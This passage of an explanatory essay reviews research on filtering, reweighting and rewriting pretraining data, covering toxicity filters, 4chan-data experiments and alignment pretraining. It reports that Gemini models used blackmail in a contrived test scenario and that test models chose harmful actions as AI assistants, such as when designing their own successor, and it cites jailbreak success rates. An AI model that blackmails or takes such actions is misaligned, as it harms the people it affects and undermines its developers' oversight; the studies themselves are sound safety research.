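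The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged, and one of the HateBase list's most frequent matches was the phrase "married to". A developer who chooses one of these tools is therefore also choosing a definition of harm, perhaps without noticing.

The last two filters in the table select for quality, and both kept a larger share of harmful sentences than of sentences overall. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The Reddit filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. This may help explain why quality filtering made a model produce more toxic text in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023).

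Filters also flag content that people would keep. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters and the safeguards on finished models, reports that people would have kept 88.5% of the content that a training filter flagged. The audited tools were especially likely to flag mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans without good reason.

### Reweighting what remains

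OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator. OpenAI deliberately removed too much, reasoning that it could always teach a model new things later but that it is "much harder to make the model forget". The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of what they removed broke no rule.

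When OpenAI asked a model trained on unfiltered data for pictures of "a ceo", most of the pictures showed men. With a model trained on filtered data, almost all of them did. Filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and the word "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often than men and that its classifiers might also be biased.

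To correct this, the company trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. It then gave each remaining image a weight in training:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered collection, the image's weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so it counts as much as four ordinary images. This gives more weight to the kinds of image that the filter made scarce. After reweighting, the frequencies of both words were within about 1% of their original values.

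Reweighting restores how often something appears, but not the variety that the filter removed. To offset the loss of African American English from C4, a developer could count each remaining page in the dialect about 1.7 times. None of those pages would contain a word on the filter's blocklist, so the model would still learn a censored version of the dialect. When OpenAI reweighted its data, it also aimed only to match the unfiltered data, in which most chief executives were already men.

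### The case for including toxic text

Some researchers argue that a model needs to train on toxic text to learn to avoid it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that removing such text made a model less likely to write abuse but also worse at recognizing it. That is a serious drawback for a website that wants to use the model for moderation.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic text also makes a model easier to correct. They trained models with about 1 billion weights on C4 and added between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist and extremist posts. The amount of clean text stayed the same. They then applied several methods of reducing toxicity and had the models continue passages from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about minorities. An automated grader scored the results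 from 0 to 100, where higher is more toxic:

| Method | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering changes some of a model's internal numbers while it writes. The researchers found the 30 components of the model that best separated toxic from harmless text, and shifted their output away from the toxic direction. Strong steering made both the clean model and the model trained on 4chan noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering barely affected their predictions, and the model trained on 4chan was less toxic with weak steering than the clean model was with strong steering.

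Li and colleagues explain this by how a model represents ideas. Each idea corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. There are more ideas than dimensions, so the directions overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for idea i, with length 1, they measure its overlap with the others as:

entanglement of i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other ideas j

If an idea had an overlap of 0 with the others, the developer could change it without affecting them. In a very small model with 12 patterns to learn and only 4 dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped more with the rest, and this overlap shrank as the researchers added examples of it. On this account, a model trained on very little abuse represents it poorly, so pushing the model away from abuse disturbs unrelated abilities.

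With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's. The best share could be different for a larger model. The clean models trained on an unusually clean corpus, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer should add 4chan to ordinary web text, which already contains abuse. The experiment isn't strong evidence about deliberate attacks either. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests to the 4chan model and 46% to the clean one, a gap that could be due to chance.

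The method also works only while the steering is applied. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it, and then the 4chan model is the more toxic of the two. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but its effect may not last. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that models trained further on cleaner text could still produce toxic text in response to certain prompts, and asked whether a model can ever fully forget such material.

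In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) report that relearning attacks easily undo earlier methods of reducing toxicity. Their method trains a small classifier to tell toxic from harmless text using the model's internal numbers, and trains the model to make the two indistinguishable. The method resisted attacks better, but they tested it only on models with up to about 2 billion weights. It also works against Li and colleagues' aim, because a model that no longer separates toxic from harmless text internally may be a poor moderator.

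### Refusing a subject and recognizing an insult

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that a model trained without medical words could still learn to refuse health questions. That model only had to detect unfamiliar words, so the finding does not necessarily contradict the evidence that filtering harms recognition.

If a developer removes abusive text from the training data, it also removes the examples a model needs to recognize abuse. Most abuse is written in ordinary words. Every word in "People like you should go back where you came from" also appears on harmless pages. Whether the sentence is hateful depends on who says it to whom, and a model learns that only from examples. A developer can remove a technical subject, by contrast, and still teach the model to decline questions about it.

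### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can also give a model those examples without the original wording. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They had a language model rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 to explain why the content was harmful. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those conversations into short moral lessons. They also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages so that software could later steer the model away from continuations likely to lead to the tag.

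They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different combinations, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Before the mathematics training, all the models refused almost every harmful request. Afterwards they differed widely:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
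| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags and steering | 8.4% |

Removing all the harmful pages made the model slightly less safe than leaving them in, which supports Li and colleagues. But training on rewritten text gave better results than training on raw text, which suggests that a model can learn what is wrong with abuse without seeing it in its original form. The two studies don't show which approach is better overall, because one measured toxic language and the other measured compliance with harmful requests.

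Rewriting also changes what a model learns about the world. Maini and colleagues include an example based on a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a gentle conversation between a parent and a child, and the printed part mentions neither Duluth nor 1920, so a historian would prefer the original. The researchers produced about 100 billion tokens of such text, so one language model's judgment and tone would influence everything that a model trained on the text learned about these subjects.

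Developers may not have to decide all this before training begins. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started with only safe pages and added the rewritten text and refusals at different points. Without steering, models trained only on safe pages were again the least safe before fine-tuning. Models that received the additions after 20% or 60% of training were often the safest, though with steering, adding them from the beginning worked better. So a developer that has left out contested text can still correct this partway through a run.

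### Traits that survive filtering

Removing examples can also fail for traits other than toxicity. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* examined three unwanted traits in Gemini models. The models expressed distress when users repeatedly told them they were wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and used blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The paper studied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, often written by another model.

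The researchers fine-tuned a Gemini model on answers to 10,000 prompts. The model acquired the confusion about dates and the tendency to blackmail when another Gemini model had written the answers, but mostly did not when other companies' models had written them. To find the prompts responsible, the researchers looked at 734 whose answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with other models' answers removed the date confusion, while dropping the prompts had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

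One possible explanation is that other answers still contain milder signs of the trait that a filter can't detect. Another is that the model infers from the remaining answers what kind of assistant it is meant to be, and fills in the rest of the character. When better answers replace the bad ones, the model has something to learn in their place. Distress depended much less on which model had written the answers, so this does not explain every trait.

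These are informal results about fine-tuning, and filtering may work differently in pretraining. The blackmail result is less clear than the one about dates, because the comparison model from the Olmo family rarely identified the opportunity for blackmail. But if traits can return after a developer removes the obvious examples from 10,000 answers, removing such examples from trillions of words of web text is unlikely to eliminate the traits completely.

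### Text about misbehaving AI

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off, including novels, news and safety research. Some researchers worry that a model will learn from it how an AI is expected to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models with 6.9 billion weights each. One trained on ordinary text and one on text without most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

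The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it two possible actions in a difficult situation, such as designing its own successor. The invented documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not those in a second set. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action:

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
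| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without most text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| With extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| With extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the bad action and explains why it rejects it. The filtered model had little chance to learn this reasoning. The filter was also broad, flagging 9.3% of the main training corpus.

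The difference lasted through fine-tuning. When the researchers also instructed the fine-tuned models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly in 9% of cases and the ordinary one in 34%. On average, though, the models with good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on tests of general ability.

Early exposure to bad examples did not make the model permanently worse either. After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model, much as Li and colleagues found for toxicity. Bad examples added near the end of pretraining, however, had a lasting effect.

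Good examples also worked when added late in training. Adding them in a final billion tokens reduced bad choices after fine-tuning to 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. Each full training run took about 20,000 chip-hours, or $40,000 at $2 per chip-hour. At the same speed, a billion tokens would cost less than $100, not counting the work of producing the documents. For this disposition, a developer that regrets what it included may be able to correct the model without removing any training data.

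The evidence is still limited. Each model comes from a single training run, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The researchers also had to decide which action counts as good. In the question about a successor, they chose following the developers' specification, which is good only if the specification is. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad values could use the same method.

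They would still filter some material, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Such descriptions raise the same concern as research on AI control, which Wei did not rule out filtering.

### Who decides what to remove

A developer can't avoid these choices by leaving everything in. Dodge and colleagues estimated that computers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages in the C4 corpus. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted only 3.4% as many. The corpus also contained more favorable language near "Jewish" than near "Arab". This gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so even a choice between respectable news sources affects what a model learns about a group.

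A filter can skew partisan text without anyone intending it. Suppose that one party's supporters swear more online, and a profanity filter removes twice as many of their pages as of their opponents'. The model would then learn that party's views largely from its opponents. The developer could reweight the remaining pages to match each party's share of the original web pages, to match its share of the vote, or to give every party equal space, but each choice favors someone.

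Extremist writing needs to be divided differently. A developer can exclude a bomb recipe in an extremist magazine as hazardous knowledge, whatever surrounds it, but moderators need a model to recognize the slogans and arguments. The effects of filtering sexual content also differ by medium. An image generator never trained on explicit images is worse at producing them, which is often what its developer wants. A text filter strict enough to have a similar effect would probably also remove medical advice and much fiction.

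Some projects have shared the decision about what to include. Stranisci and Hardmeier mention that the organizers of the corpus for BLOOM, an open-weight model, held events where language researchers chose websites for it. This brings in more points of view, but it leaves out most of the people the websites describe.

Disclosure is easier and more widely useful. Abusive and partisan text is already easy to find, unlike the documents a weapons filter removes, so publishing the filter and a sample of what it removed adds little danger. Dodge and colleagues released C4 both with and without the word-list filter, so anyone who disagrees with the list can train on the other version. Maini and colleagues propose a standard report card for every corpus, showing the distribution of its safety scores and how often each kind of harmful content appears. The report card would be more useful if it also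 showed how much text the filter removed in each dialect and about each group.

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones usually describe data filters only in general terms. Without details, outsiders can't tell whether a model produces little text about a group because the web contains little or because a filter removed the pages.

Disclosure doesn't change how a model behaves, so developers still have to decide how to handle contested content. Removal makes sense for narrow categories with few legitimate users, such as explicit images in the training data of a general picture generator. For most other contested text, the experiments support keeping the subject in the corpus and adding context, better examples or new weights. This matters most for open-weight models, because users can switch off steering but can't as easily undo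 what a model learned in pretraining. The advantage that Maini and colleagues found persisted after fine-tuning on mathematics, but someone who wants an abusive model can still fine-tune one on posts from 4chan.
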